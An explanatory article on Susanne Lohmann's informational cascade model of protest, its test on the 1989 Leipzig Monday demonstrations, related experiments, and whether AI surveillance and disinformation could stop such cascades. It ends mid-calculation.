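# Susanne Lohmann's informational cascade model of protest and the effects of AI on revolt

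## How protest turnout can reveal hidden opposition

The informational cascade model of protest is a theory of how street demonstrations can bring down a government that seemed secure. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann developed it in the early 1990s, mainly to explain the collapse of communist East Germany. In her account, demonstrations matter chiefly for what they reveal about public opinion. People who privately dislike their government usually do not know how many others feel the same way, and an unexpectedly large crowd is evidence that many do. People now use the same reasoning to argue about whether AI surveillance could prevent revolts and why widespread worry about AI has produced only small protests.

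East Germany is a hard case for any theory of revolution. In June 1953 half a million people rose against the regime, which put the revolt down by force. The country then saw no mass demonstrations for 36 years, as Lohmann recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). In September 1989 people in Leipzig began to march on Mondays. Six weeks later more than 300,000 were on the streets. The Berlin Wall fell within days, and in less than a year the state no longer existed. Many of the grievances were old, so a theory has to explain why mass protest returned only in 1989 and why it grew so quickly.

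### Thresholds, hidden preferences and herds

A crowd's behaviour can be a very poor guide to what its members want. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the share of a group that must already have joined a riot before that person will join. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the process runs until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator breaks the window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter's rioters join because numbers make rioting safer, and they need not learn anything about the government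 from watching each other.

The economist Timur Kuran gave one reason why nobody can see the thresholds in advance: people may state views in public that they don't hold in private, which he called preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989), each person weighs the rewards and punishments for a public stance against the discomfort of lying. While the opposition looks weak, most people publicly side with the government, whatever they think. In one of Kuran's worked cases, the opposition shrinks back to nothing if people expect it to have less than 20% support, but grows until everyone has joined if they expect a little more than 20%. A regime can therefore look solid to everybody, including its opponents, when it is one small shock away from collapse. Kuran's best example is Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure 16 months before the monarchy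 ended. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace the Shah, was privately telling associates that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest.

The word "cascade" comes from work on a different problem, the tendency of people to copy one another. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person does best to follow earlier people and disregard their own information. Suppose that people decide one after another whether to adopt something of unknown value. Each has a private hint that is right more often than not, and each can see the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. If the first two people adopt, the third should adopt too, even if their own hint points the other way, because the two earlier choices outweigh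 it. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's choice, since the third would have adopted regardless, and so is in the same position and should also adopt, as should everyone after them. By the paper's formula, when each hint is right 70% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time, only slightly better than the 30% error rate of one person deciding alone. Because the crowd's choice rests on so little information, a small piece of public news can reverse it.

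Lohmann took the phrase from that paper, as she acknowledged in a note to *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the article that sets out her model, but she uses it in nearly the opposite sense. A cascade in the strict sense begins when learning stops, whereas Lohmann's is a series of protests in which each turnout adds to what the public knows. Her later article, *Collective Action Cascades* (2000), presents the disorder of mass movements as a by-product of a powerful mechanism for pooling scattered information. The strict idea applies only to a marginal part of her theory, the people who march regardless of what they know. Her looser usage has stuck, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) includes her work in its survey of cascade models. The difference matters for readers who come to Lohmann from economics, because a strict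 cascade often ends in error, while a series of marches in her sense should bring public belief closer to the truth.

### How the model works

In the 1994 model citizens do not know how bad their regime is. Each has only a fragment of the evidence, and the protests put the fragments together. The process runs in rounds:

1. Each citizen starts with private information, which is whatever they have experienced of the regime and others cannot see. One person has had a relative arrested, say, and another has had no trouble at all.
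2. Each decides whether to march. Marching is costly, since it can mean arrest, injury or a lost job, although the cost falls as more people take part. A person joins if the cost lies below a certain level, their cutpoint, and stays at home if it lies above. Bad experiences of the regime make people readier to bear the cost.
3. Everyone sees how many people marched and compares the figure with what they had expected.
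4. Everyone revises their beliefs. A turnout above expectation suggests that many others have had bad experiences too, and that the regime is worse than people thought. A turnout below expectation suggests the reverse.
5. In the next round everyone decides again, with the new beliefs and with new expectations about the size of the crowd.

The sequence can end with the fall of the regime, once enough information is public to show that more than a critical number of people would prefer an alternative. It can also end because turnout disappoints and the moderates stop protesting, or because further protests would reveal nothing new. Lohmann gives this last reason for the slow decline of the Leipzig marches after the regime had lost its hold. A march through the middle of a city is harder to miss than an opinion poll. Lohmann considered whether polls might also have informed the public in East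 Germany, and thought their effect negligible because most of the public had never heard of the results.

Some people's decision to protest reveals more than others'. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) shows this for a case in which a political leader observes the protest and decides whether to change policy. Some extremists protest regardless of what they know, to push the leader their way. Other people stay at home in the hope that an ill-informed leader will choose what they want. Moderates who are nearly indifferent between the policies also stay at home, because they have too little at stake. Only the turnout of what Lohmann calls activist moderates is informative, because they care enough to act but their decision depends on what they have seen. A sensible leader therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the crowd before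 drawing any conclusion. In the dynamic version of the theory, ordinary citizens make the same subtraction when they observe each other's turnout.

The size of a protest therefore means little unless it is compared with what observers expected. If they expect 50 hardened dissidents and 500 people come, including teachers and bus drivers with no history of dissent, the regime has a serious problem. A crowd of 100,000 is two hundred times larger, but it is a setback for the organisers if observers expected 150,000. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that a small protest can set off explosive growth if it exceeds expectations, and that a movement can collapse quickly after a large protest that falls only modestly short of them.

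### What the model leaves out

Lohmann acknowledged her model's simplifications, mostly in the notes to the 1994 article. In the model, regime supporters cannot hold marches and can only stay at home, so the number of anti-government marchers is the only public evidence. She covered rival demonstrations in a separate paper, but without the week-to-week dynamics. Leaving pro-government marches out of the model is a substantial omission for most countries, because a government under pressure can usually fill a square with its own supporters, and the size of that crowd would also be evidence.

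Another assumption matters more for testing the theory against events. Citizens in the model learn how bad the regime is, but not how harshly it will treat protesters. How the police behave one Monday does not change anyone's estimate of the danger on the next. Lohmann noted that a more complex model would allow for this. Her model therefore leaves out an obvious rival explanation for growing crowds, that people saw a march end without bloodshed and concluded that marching was safe. Turnout could rise for that reason even if nobody had changed their mind about the regime.

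The remaining assumptions are more technical. People do not discount the future, though Lohmann says some discounting would leave the results much the same. Everyone follows a fixed cutpoint rule, but for some parameter values no such equilibrium exists, and people may have to randomise. Lohmann does not model how an individual decides to stop supporting the regime, which is a separate decision from marching. The mechanism also works only if people can see and believe the turnout figure and have a fair idea of how many would have marched anyway. Surveillance and false reports could interfere with either.

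### Why anyone marches

All this assumes that some moderates march, but by a well-known argument, marching is not in their interest. If the regime falls, everyone benefits whether or not they took part. Taking part is dangerous and one person rarely changes the outcome, so each person does better to leave it to others. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, review fifty years of attempts to resolve this "paradox of revolution" and find none fully satisfactory. They particularly criticize Kuran's account of the first protesters. In Kuran's model, each person assumes they cannot influence the political outcome and thinks only about reputation and integrity, which explains why people join a movement that is already growing. But if everyone believes they are alone in their discontent, it is hard to see why the first few would expect anybody to follow.

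The German sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues offered a psychological explanation for the Leipzig protests, arguing that people overestimate their own influence. In a 1997 essay reviewing their book, Lohmann replied that protest can be explained without this illusion. In her example, ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt. Each person values a new regime at 1 and the old one at 0. Each also has a private cost of marching, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and marches if that cost is below a cutpoint C, which is the same for everyone.

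Consider one of the ten. Their marching changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other nine march, since with fewer the revolt fails anyway and with more it succeeds anyway. Because costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that any given person marches is C itself. There are 36 ways to pick two people out of nine, so the probability of being decisive is 36C²(1 − C)⁷. The benefit of success is 1, so this probability is also the expected gain from marching. A person whose cost is exactly at the cutpoint must be indifferent between marching and staying at home, which gives the condition

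36C²(1 − C)⁷ = C

The equation has three solutions:

| Cutpoint C | Average number of marchers | Chance that the revolt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.036 | 0.4 | about 0.5% |
| 0.282 | 2.8 | about 57% |

At a cutpoint of zero, nobody marches because nobody expects anyone else to, and one person alone can't reach the three needed. At 0.282, the revolt is more likely than not to succeed, and everyone who joins acts in their own interest and judges the odds correctly. The ten people have the same wishes and draw their costs from the same range in every row. Only their expectations of one another change between rows, which helps explain how a population can be silent for years and then rise without having changed its opinions.

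Lohmann also tested what happens if everyone overestimates their chance of being decisive by 10%. The high cutpoint rises from 0.282 to 0.297, but the low one falls from 0.036 to 0.032 and the zero solution does not change. So people do not need to overestimate their influence in order to protest, and doing so does not reliably increase protest.

The ten-person example is hard to extend to large crowds. Lohmann wrote that the real challenge to this kind of theory is the turnout of huge numbers of people. If the costs stay the same but 300 people out of 1,000 must march, the chance that exactly 299 of the others turn out never exceeds about 3%, whatever the cutpoint, and the only solution left is zero. Costs that shrink as the crowd grows, as they do in the 1994 model, reduce the problem, because even a tiny chance of making a difference can justify a tiny cost. But they probably do not remove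 it for a crowd of 300,000. The example also does not establish which of the three solutions a real population will end up in, or what would move it from one to another.

### A worked example with 100 citizens

The following example, whose numbers are illustrative and not Lohmann's, shows how observers could use the size of a protest to judge a regime. Of 100 citizens, 10 are extremists who always march and 90 are moderates. Each moderate marches with probability 0.2 if the regime is malign and 0.1 if it is tolerable, independently of the others. The expected turnout is then 10 + 18 = 28 under a malign regime and 10 + 9 = 19 under a tolerable one. Before the march, everyone thinks there is a 25% chance that the regime is malign.

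Suppose that 25 people come. Observers take away the 10 extremists and are left with 15 moderates who marched and 75 who did not. Each moderate who marched is twice as probable under a malign regime (0.2 against 0.1), and each who stayed at home is 8/9 as probable (0.8 against 0.9). Multiplying these together gives 2¹⁵ × (8/9)⁷⁵, or about 4.8. This is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the observed turnout is if the regime is malign than if it is tolerable. The starting odds were 1 to 3. Multiplied by 4.8 they become about 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of 61%. Other turnouts work the same way:

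| Turnout | Moderates marching | Belief that the regime is malign |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9 | 1% |
| 22 | 12 | 12% |
| 23 | 13 | 24% |
| 25 | 15 | 61% |
| 28 | 18 | 95% |

An increase in turnout from 22 to 25 people changes the public's view of the regime from probably tolerable to probably intolerable. About three quarters of citizens stay home in both cases, and a government that looked only at that share would see no reason to worry.

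The result depends entirely on who the 25 are. If observers knew that every one of them was an extremist, the marchers' presence would be equally probable under either kind of regime, and nobody would learn anything from it. (The absence of moderates would be informative, and in the government's favour.)

The same arithmetic shows how a much bigger protest can end a movement. After the first march, belief that the regime is malign stands at 61%, and marching looks both safer and more worthwhile. Suppose that in the second week each moderate marches with probability 0.5 if the regime is malign and 0.4 if it is tolerable, independently of the first week's decisions. The expected turnout is now 55 if the regime is malign and 46 if it is tolerable. If 46 people come, the crowd is almost twice the size of the first one, but it matches the turnout expected under a tolerable regime, so belief that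 the regime is malign drops to about 21%. Many of the moderates who marched that week would have little reason to come back for a third.

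## What Leipzig and later experiments show about the model

Lohmann tested the model on 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between September 1989 and April 1991. Leipzig had the most marchers in autumn 1989, both in total and as a share of the local population, although the largest single demonstration of the revolution was in East Berlin on 4 November. Leipzig's marches also happened every week in the same place, so people could easily compare one crowd with the last.

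### The 42 Mondays

The demonstrations grew out of prayers for peace that St Nicholas Church had hosted since 1982. On 4 September 1989 about 1,200 people gathered at the church with banners calling for "an open country with free people", according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling communist party). Lohmann's series starts on 25 September, when several thousand people marched, and more came on 2 October.

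On 7 October, East Germany's 40th anniversary, police used force against protesters and arrested about 500 people around the country. The government assembled some 8,000 police and armed troops in Leipzig for the following Monday, 9 October. Rumours spread that hospitals were stocking extra blood, and many people feared a repeat of the massacre in Beijing four months earlier. Six well-known citizens, including the conductor Kurt Masur and local party officials, broadcast an appeal for calm. Tens of thousands still marched that Monday. The local commanders, who had no precise orders from Berlin and had not expected so many people, withdrew their forces.

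About 120,000 people came on 16 October. The state press had called the anniversary protesters rioters, but on 17 October it printed a few lines acknowledging that "tens of thousands" had demonstrated in Leipzig. Erich Honecker, the party leader, lost his post on 18 October. Turnout peaked on 6 November, when by Lohmann's figure more than 300,000 people marched in a city of about 500,000. Some of the marchers came from the surrounding district. The Berlin Wall opened three days later.

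Smaller marches went on, with interruptions, for another year and a half:

| Cycle | Demonstrations | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September to 18 December 1989 | 13 | Collapse of the regime |
| 8 January to 12 March 1990 | 10 | Campaign for the first free election, on 18 March |
| 10 September to 22 October 1990 | 7 | German unification, on 3 October |
| 21 January to 18 February 1991 | 5 | Gulf War |
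| 4 March to 22 April 1991 | 7 | Rising unemployment in the former East |

The first marchers wanted freedom to travel and a democratic government. By the end of 1989 many were calling for reunification as well.

Lohmann interprets the growth of the first cycle of marches as hidden information becoming public. The marches "died a slow death" once they had little left to reveal.

The decline is weak evidence for this account, since almost any theory predicts that protests shrink once the protesters have won. The growth is more useful, because the rival explanation, that people marched because marching had become safe, fails for 9 October, when the danger looked greater than ever and the crowd still grew. The turnout on 2 October may have brought people out that day, as the model implies. But so may anger at the police violence on 7 October, which people could have seen or heard about without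 learning anything from the size of a crowd. The jump on 16 October doesn't help to decide between the model and the safety explanation, because by then everyone knew that a huge crowd had come the week before and that the soldiers had not fired.

The turnout figures are uncertain. Histories usually give 70,000 for 9 October, though some accounts give only "more than 40,000". In *The Production of Historical "Facts"*, Opp (2011) argues that the 70,000 figure is clearly wrong and became a convention through repetition. In the German version, *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, he blames careless handling of data, not faking. Another widely repeated count is 320,000 marchers on 23 October. If that is right, the crowds had reached roughly their full size two weeks before Lohmann's peak.

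A bigger problem for the model is that nobody recorded how many people Leipzigers expected each Monday. Without that number, it is too easy to call every growing crowd a surprise and every shrinking one a disappointment. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, criticise research that picks movements that have already become large and successful, and cite Lohmann's article as an example. They warn that if researchers ask participants afterwards what they had expected, the outcome affects the answers. Leipzig therefore shows that a revolution can unfold in the way the model describes, but not how often similar marches fizzle out, or that learning from turnout was the main cause in 1989.

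### Rival explanations for the crowds

*Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995) provides the most detailed survey evidence. In November and December 1990, Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents about autumn 1989 and interviewed 209 members of opposition groups. They found that political discontent was a major reason for taking part, but economic discontent was not. Many respondents said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Opp, Voss and Gern used these answers to argue that protesters overestimated their own influence.

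Lohmann praised the book but objected that the survey could not distinguish exaggerated beliefs from accurate ones. People who judged the odds correctly could also have said that they might make a difference, as in her ten-person revolt. She also distrusted the answers, because people lose nothing by answering a survey inaccurately and their replies shift with the wording and order of the questions. Above all, she saw a "mind-boggling" potential for hindsight bias. The respondents already knew that the protests had succeeded, and she doubted that they would have answered the same way after a failed revolution.

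Opp replied that people can learn much more about the protesters' actual attitudes from the surveys than from a formal model with unrealistic assumptions and no empirical input. He is probably right that people overestimated their influence. One person's chance of deciding the outcome in a crowd of 70,000 is minute, and Lohmann allowed that people may overestimate it. But given her objections, the survey does not show that this belief caused the turnout. The belief also explains little of the marches' growth unless it became stronger from week to week, which a single survey a year later could not measure.

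Opp's second explanation is easier to combine with the model. He and his co-authors described Leipzig as a perfect example of a focal point, a time and place that people can converge on without anybody arranging it. Anyone who wanted to protest knew to go to St Nicholas Church on a Monday evening. That helps explain why the marches started in Leipzig and how they could happen without an organiser. It doesn't explain the timing, because the prayers had been going on for seven years. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union are probably part of the reason, and Lohmann cites research suggesting that they made protest in East Germany less risky. A focal point also makes turnout easier to interpret, because people who go to the same square every week can compare the crowd with the previous week's.

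Emigration makes it harder to tell how much the protests themselves revealed. Thousands of East Germans left for the West in the late summer and autumn of 1989, many through the West German embassy in Prague. The model implies that leaving should reveal discontent in the same way as marching, as long as it involves sacrifice, and Lohmann cites polls showing that it did. Among people who emigrated between August and November, 35% of those looking for work had not found any by the time of the poll, and 19% of the whole sample were thinking of going back. She treats emigration and protest as complementary, which is plausible, but it means that East Germans were receiving two kinds of evidence about their neighbours at the same time. They would have learned some of the same things from the departures even if nobody had marched.

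Recent research on Protestant pastors raises the separate question of how spontaneous the protests were. Johannes Buggle, Max Deter and Martin Lange traced where more than 1,600 pastors had studied and worked, and used this to map the personal connections between 645 East German cities. They compared the map with weekly records of protests. According to the University of Potsdam's *Peaceful Revolution*, a 2025 account of the study, a connection between two cities raised the probability of a protest in the following week by 4.9 percentage points. Protests were rare, so this was an increase of more than 60%. The effect was stronger for connections to Leipzig. Politically minded pastors might have chosen to live in rebellious towns, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only connections from first jobs, which the church authorities usually assigned. They estimate that without the networks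 there would have been 380 protests in the ten weeks of the revolution instead of 566.

This is consistent with the finding of Opp and colleagues that no group organised the march of 9 October, because the study measures whether protests broke out in a town and gives little information about how many people joined each one. But the study's result complicates the model, in which everybody sees the same turnout. The networks mattered most in cities far from Leipzig, where news travelled less easily, so some people seem to have relied on a trusted contact to learn what was happening. The pastors may have passed on practical help as well as news, and the published figures don't separate the two.

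### Experiments on expected turnout

Nobody can now measure what Leipzigers expected, so researchers have turned to current protests, where they can measure expectations beforehand and change them. Cantoni and colleagues did this with 1,234 university students in Hong Kong before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week ahead, they asked the students whether they planned to go and what share of the other participants they thought planned to go. The true share was 17%. The day before the march, they gave this figure to a random two thirds of the students and asked everyone to predict actual attendance. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone.

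When students heard the true figure, those who had guessed too low raised their predictions and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high lowered theirs and became more likely to march. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and group sizes.

| First guess | Effect of the 17% figure on predicted attendance | Marched without the figure | Marched with the figure |
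|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | up 4.5 points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | down 9.5 points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

The results imply that each extra percentage point of expected attendance reduced a student's probability of going by about half a percentage point, though Cantoni and colleagues warn against reading that number too literally. They suggest three reasons for the effect. Students may have felt less needed in a large march. They expected a police crackdown to be more likely if the march was large. And a small march is a better place to show radical friends one's commitment. The statistical tests hold up, but only 37 students marched, and the baseline for the larger effect is one marcher in a group of 113 students.

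*Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* (Canen and Chakraborty, 2022) questions whether the experiment measured expectations correctly. Students earned a bonus if their guess was within two percentage points of the truth, so their best strategy was to name the figure they thought most likely rather than their average expectation. Suppose a student thinks 14% is most likely but gives some weight to much larger figures, so that her average is 27%. When she hears that the answer is 17%, her most likely figure goes up and her average goes down. If she then stays at home, she will seem to be free-riding on a larger expected crowd, although on average she now expects a smaller one. In the paper's simulation, the most likely figure and the average would move in opposite directions for 34.8% of beliefs.

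The criticism is weaker than that number makes it seem. The simulation uses a family of distributions in which a person's average always lies between their most likely figure and 50%. A student who guessed above 17% therefore also had an average above 17%, and would have lowered both. So the simulated reversals all occur among students who guessed low, and the measured effect was smaller for them anyway. Canen and Chakraborty construct a separate example in which someone's most likely figure is 30% and their average is just under 17%, but they offer no evidence that many students thought that way.

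If the Hong Kong result is right, it is a problem for many models of protest, including Kuran's and Granovetter's, in which a larger expected crowd always makes people readier to join. It is less of a problem for Lohmann's, which already includes free-riding. In her ten-person revolt, one person's chance of being decisive drops from about 31% to 7% as the probability that each of the others marches rises from 0.22 to 0.5. The experiment tests how expected turnout affects the decision to march. Her central claim is about a later step, where people see how many came and revise their opinion of the regime, which they can do even if they free-ride.

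Free-riding threatens the growth of a cascade. If a surprisingly large crowd leads people to expect another one and therefore stay at home, the movement will stall even though everybody has learned from the turnout. For the marches to keep growing, the new information and the greater safety of a large crowd have to outweigh the temptation to leave protesting to others. In Leipzig they evidently did, at least until November.

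Hong Kong probably differs from Leipzig here, because the July march was an annual event and the students' opposition was hardly a secret. When the researchers asked some students directly, 92% said they had an unfavourable view of the Chinese Communist Party. The figure was about the same among others, who were surveyed with a technique that let them answer without revealing their individual views. With so little opposition hidden, students could not learn much about it from news of their classmates' plans. Cantoni and colleagues expect larger crowds to attract people in one-off uprisings and in places where all protest is illegal, such as much of Eastern Europe before 1989. But they also compare the July marches to the Leipzig Mondays, because both took place on a regular schedule and the authorities tolerated both up to a point. Leipzig in October 1989 fits both descriptions, so their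 distinction doesn't settle which way free-riding worked there.

A German experiment suggests that the answer also depends on who is protesting. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2021) studied two rallies by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, and the left-wing counter-protests against them. They recruited 1,464 potential protesters, 897 on the right and 567 on the left according to the paper's appendix (the main results table swaps these two numbers). Each person saw a high or a low expert forecast of turnout for their own side's protest and, separately, for the other side's. The high and low forecasts were 10,000 and 5,000 in Berlin, and 3,000 and 1,000 in Erfurt.

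The high forecast for their own side made AfD supporters less willing to go, by 0.15 standard deviations or about 6 percentage points, and left-wing respondents more willing, by 0.17 standard deviations, also about 6 points. These figures measure stated intentions. The researchers also asked people to send a photo of themselves at the protest, but few did so in Berlin and none in Erfurt. The Berlin photos show the same pattern, although the effect on the right is not statistically significant and the effect on the left is only marginally so. The forecasts shifted AfD supporters' expectations much less than those of the left (0.16 standard deviations against 0.41), so the drop in their willingness to march is surprisingly large.

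Hager and colleagues think the difference is mainly social. The left-wing respondents had been to more protests and found them more fun, and the counter-protests had music and wider public approval. With only four protests, this is just a reasonable guess. Forecasts for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group. That slightly eases the concern that Lohmann's model leaves out marches by government supporters, though the result covers only the decision to march and not what onlookers conclude from a rival crowd.

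*Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2019) reports another Hong Kong experiment, which comes closer to the week-to-week dynamics. The researchers used indirect incentives to get randomly chosen students to attend one march. Those students were more likely to attend again a year later, but their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. So people can keep protesting without learning anything new about the regime, which may explain some of the steady attendance in Leipzig. The result is less informative about newcomers, who must have accounted for most of the growth from several thousand marchers to more than 300,000.

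None of these experiments tested whether people change their minds about a government after seeing an unexpected turnout. The 2016 march in Hong Kong would have been a good opportunity. The day before, the students in the study predicted on average that about 143,000 people would come, but only 26,000 did. Cantoni and colleagues surveyed the students again two weeks later and asked whether they had marched, but not what they had concluded from the low turnout.

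## Whether AI surveillance and disinformation could stop a cascade

A government that wanted to prevent another Leipzig could make marching so dangerous that moderates stay at home, find the first protesters and stop them before they set off, or spread so much false information that nobody trusts a report of a large crowd. AI might help with all three. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) discusses similar methods, including mass surveillance, predictive policing and control of information, and argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices and lowers their cost.

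Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, cite Lohmann's 1994 article for the point that people's willingness to protest depends on what they expect others to do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it puts any real pressure on the government. They cite the political scientist Steven Feldstein for this, not Lohmann. Their wider concern is that people will gradually lose influence over their governments as AI replaces human workers, officials and soldiers.

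### Raising the cost of marching

Large crowds protect marchers partly because the police can't arrest everyone on the day. Facial recognition weakens this protection, because officers can identify marchers from video and visit them one at a time over the following weeks.

The 100-citizen example shows what this could do to the information in a protest. Suppose that the 10 extremists march as before, but new cameras cut each moderate's probability of marching from 0.2 to 0.04 if the regime is malign, and from 0.1 to 0.02 if it is tolerable. Expected turnout is now about 14 under a malign regime and 12 under a tolerable one, so the two are much harder to tell apart. The average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under a malign regime measures how much evidence a march provides. Before and after the cameras it is

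90 × [0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9)] ≈ 4.0

90 × [0.04 ln(0.04/0.02) + 0.96 ln(0.96/0.98)] ≈ 0.7

The logarithms of separate pieces of evidence add up, so five or six marches under the cameras would reveal as much as one did before. That would give the government several more weeks to respond.

But each moderate who still marches is now stronger evidence. The table shows how far a given turnout moves people from their starting belief of 25%, depending on whether they know about the new danger.

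| Turnout | Belief that the regime is malign, if people know about the cameras | Belief if they assume the old risks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 14 | 48% | under 0.1% |
| 16 | 79% | 0.1% |
| 18 | 94% | 0.5% |

Someone who sees 14 marchers and knows about the cameras concludes that the regime is about as likely to be malign as not, while someone who doesn't know about the cameras concludes that almost everybody is content. The regime wants potential marchers to fear the danger and onlookers to be unaware of it, but these are the same people. Surveillance deters only those who know about it, and they can allow for it when they judge the size of a crowd. The regime can avoid this problem if each person underestimates how frightened the others are and so mistakes their fear for satisfaction.

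The most direct evidence that police AI reduces unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. They found that local police bought more of this technology after unrest. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less police AI would therefore be misleading, since the places with more unrest would also have more AI.

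To get around this, the researchers used weather conditions that make local unrest more likely, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They found that these conditions increased unrest less in places where the police had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half when the police had also bought surveillance cameras. Facial-recognition contracts with other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects richer or better-run local governments.

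The estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only two of the four main versions of the analysis. Only about a quarter of the episodes are protests. The rest include public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott, although the pattern is similar for each type. More importantly for Lohmann's model, the data cover the number of episodes but not the number of participants, so they can't show whether the technology frightened moderates, helped the police catch organisers, or changed what anybody believed about the government. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. However, their data end in 2020, and the technology has improved a great deal since.

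Surveillance may deter people partly through its reputation. In Olvera's *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), Feldstein, who has interviewed security officials around the world, says that agencies often present their systems as more powerful than they are. A camera that doesn't work can still deter people who think it does. When news of American internet surveillance broke in June 2013, visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell at once, although only the public's knowledge of the surveillance had changed.

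Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, use the Wikipedia case to illustrate a model of how far surveillance and punishment can suppress dissent. In the model, each person has a level of dissent they would like to express and a degree of boldness. The authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. It can silence any population by tolerating no dissent, watching everything and threatening a punishment harsh enough to deter even the boldest, and it never has to carry out the threat if people believe it.

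A government that starts out moderate and adjusts by trial and error may not get that far. In simulations with 100,000 people, the outcome depended on how much punishment people were willing to endure early on. Punishing many people takes a lot of resources, so early defiance could deter the authority from adopting harsher policies. If AI reduced the resources needed, early defiance would presumably deter the authority less. However, the model cannot produce a cascade in Lohmann's sense, because people in it respond only to the authority and learn nothing from each other.

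### Finding the first protesters

In Granovetter's crowd of 100, the police could prevent the riot by detaining the one person with a threshold of 0. Lohmann's theory suggests that early arrests would be less decisive. The people the police already know about are mostly extremists, whose presence at a march reveals little.

Suppose the police detain all 10 extremists the night before the march and 15 moderates still turn up. Onlookers who have heard about the arrests know that all 15 are moderates, and their belief that the regime is malign rises to 61%, as it did when 25 people marched. Onlookers who don't know about the arrests assume that 10 of the marchers are extremists, infer that only five are moderates, and conclude that the regime is almost certainly tolerable. So preventive arrests suppress information mainly when they are secret. Even public arrests can stop a movement in other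 ways, since a smaller crowd is more dangerous to join.

To remove the informative protesters, the police would have to predict which people with no record of dissent are about to march. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI is far less reliable at this than at recognising someone already on file. In one example, a 99% accurate system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It catches most of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. The police anger the public if they act on every alarm, but miss more of the real threats if they raise the threshold.

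Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that better AI cannot remove this dilemma, but greater accuracy can reduce it. With 99.99% accuracy there would be about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000, few enough for police to check by hand. A government can also tolerate many false alarms if its response is mild, such as a warning message or a blocked train ticket.

Their point about data is stronger. People change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes a study in which Eddie Yang applied a Chinese social media company's model for spotting sensitive content to 10 million posts. Yang found that preference falsification and self-censorship can cripple such systems by giving them bad data to learn from.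 In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the censorship researcher Molly Roberts says this could be worst in a crisis, because people suddenly write things they had never dared to write and the software has no earlier examples to learn from. A cascade would begin at such a moment, so censors relying on the software might be as surprised as everybody else by how many people opposed the government.

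China's experience in 2022 fits both sides of the argument. During the pandemic, every resident had a coloured health code that determined whether they could travel. When a banking scandal broke in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. This worked as prevention but also showed the public that officials would misuse the system. In November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, many holding blank sheets of paper. On 7 December, the government announced its broadest easing of the rules since the pandemic began. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters, and the leadership stayed in power.

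In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out that this movement grew over months despite heavy censorship, and that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising. They accept that surveillance may still prevent some protests, so their evidence doesn't contradict that of Beraja and colleagues. Many of the incidents concern unpaid wages, land seizures or local corruption. People can see many protests of this kind without learning much about support for the national government.

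### Corrupting what people learn

Surveillance reduces the number of people who march. Disinformation can leave the march alone and damage the reports of it. In the original version of the example, with no cameras, a reliable report of 25 marchers raised belief that the regime was malign from 25% to 61%. Now suppose that half of all turnout reports are false, and that the false ones give the figure 25 in 8% of cases, whatever really happened. A true report would give 25 with probability 8.1% under a malign regime and 1.7% under a tolerable one. The likelihood ratio for a report that might be either true or false is

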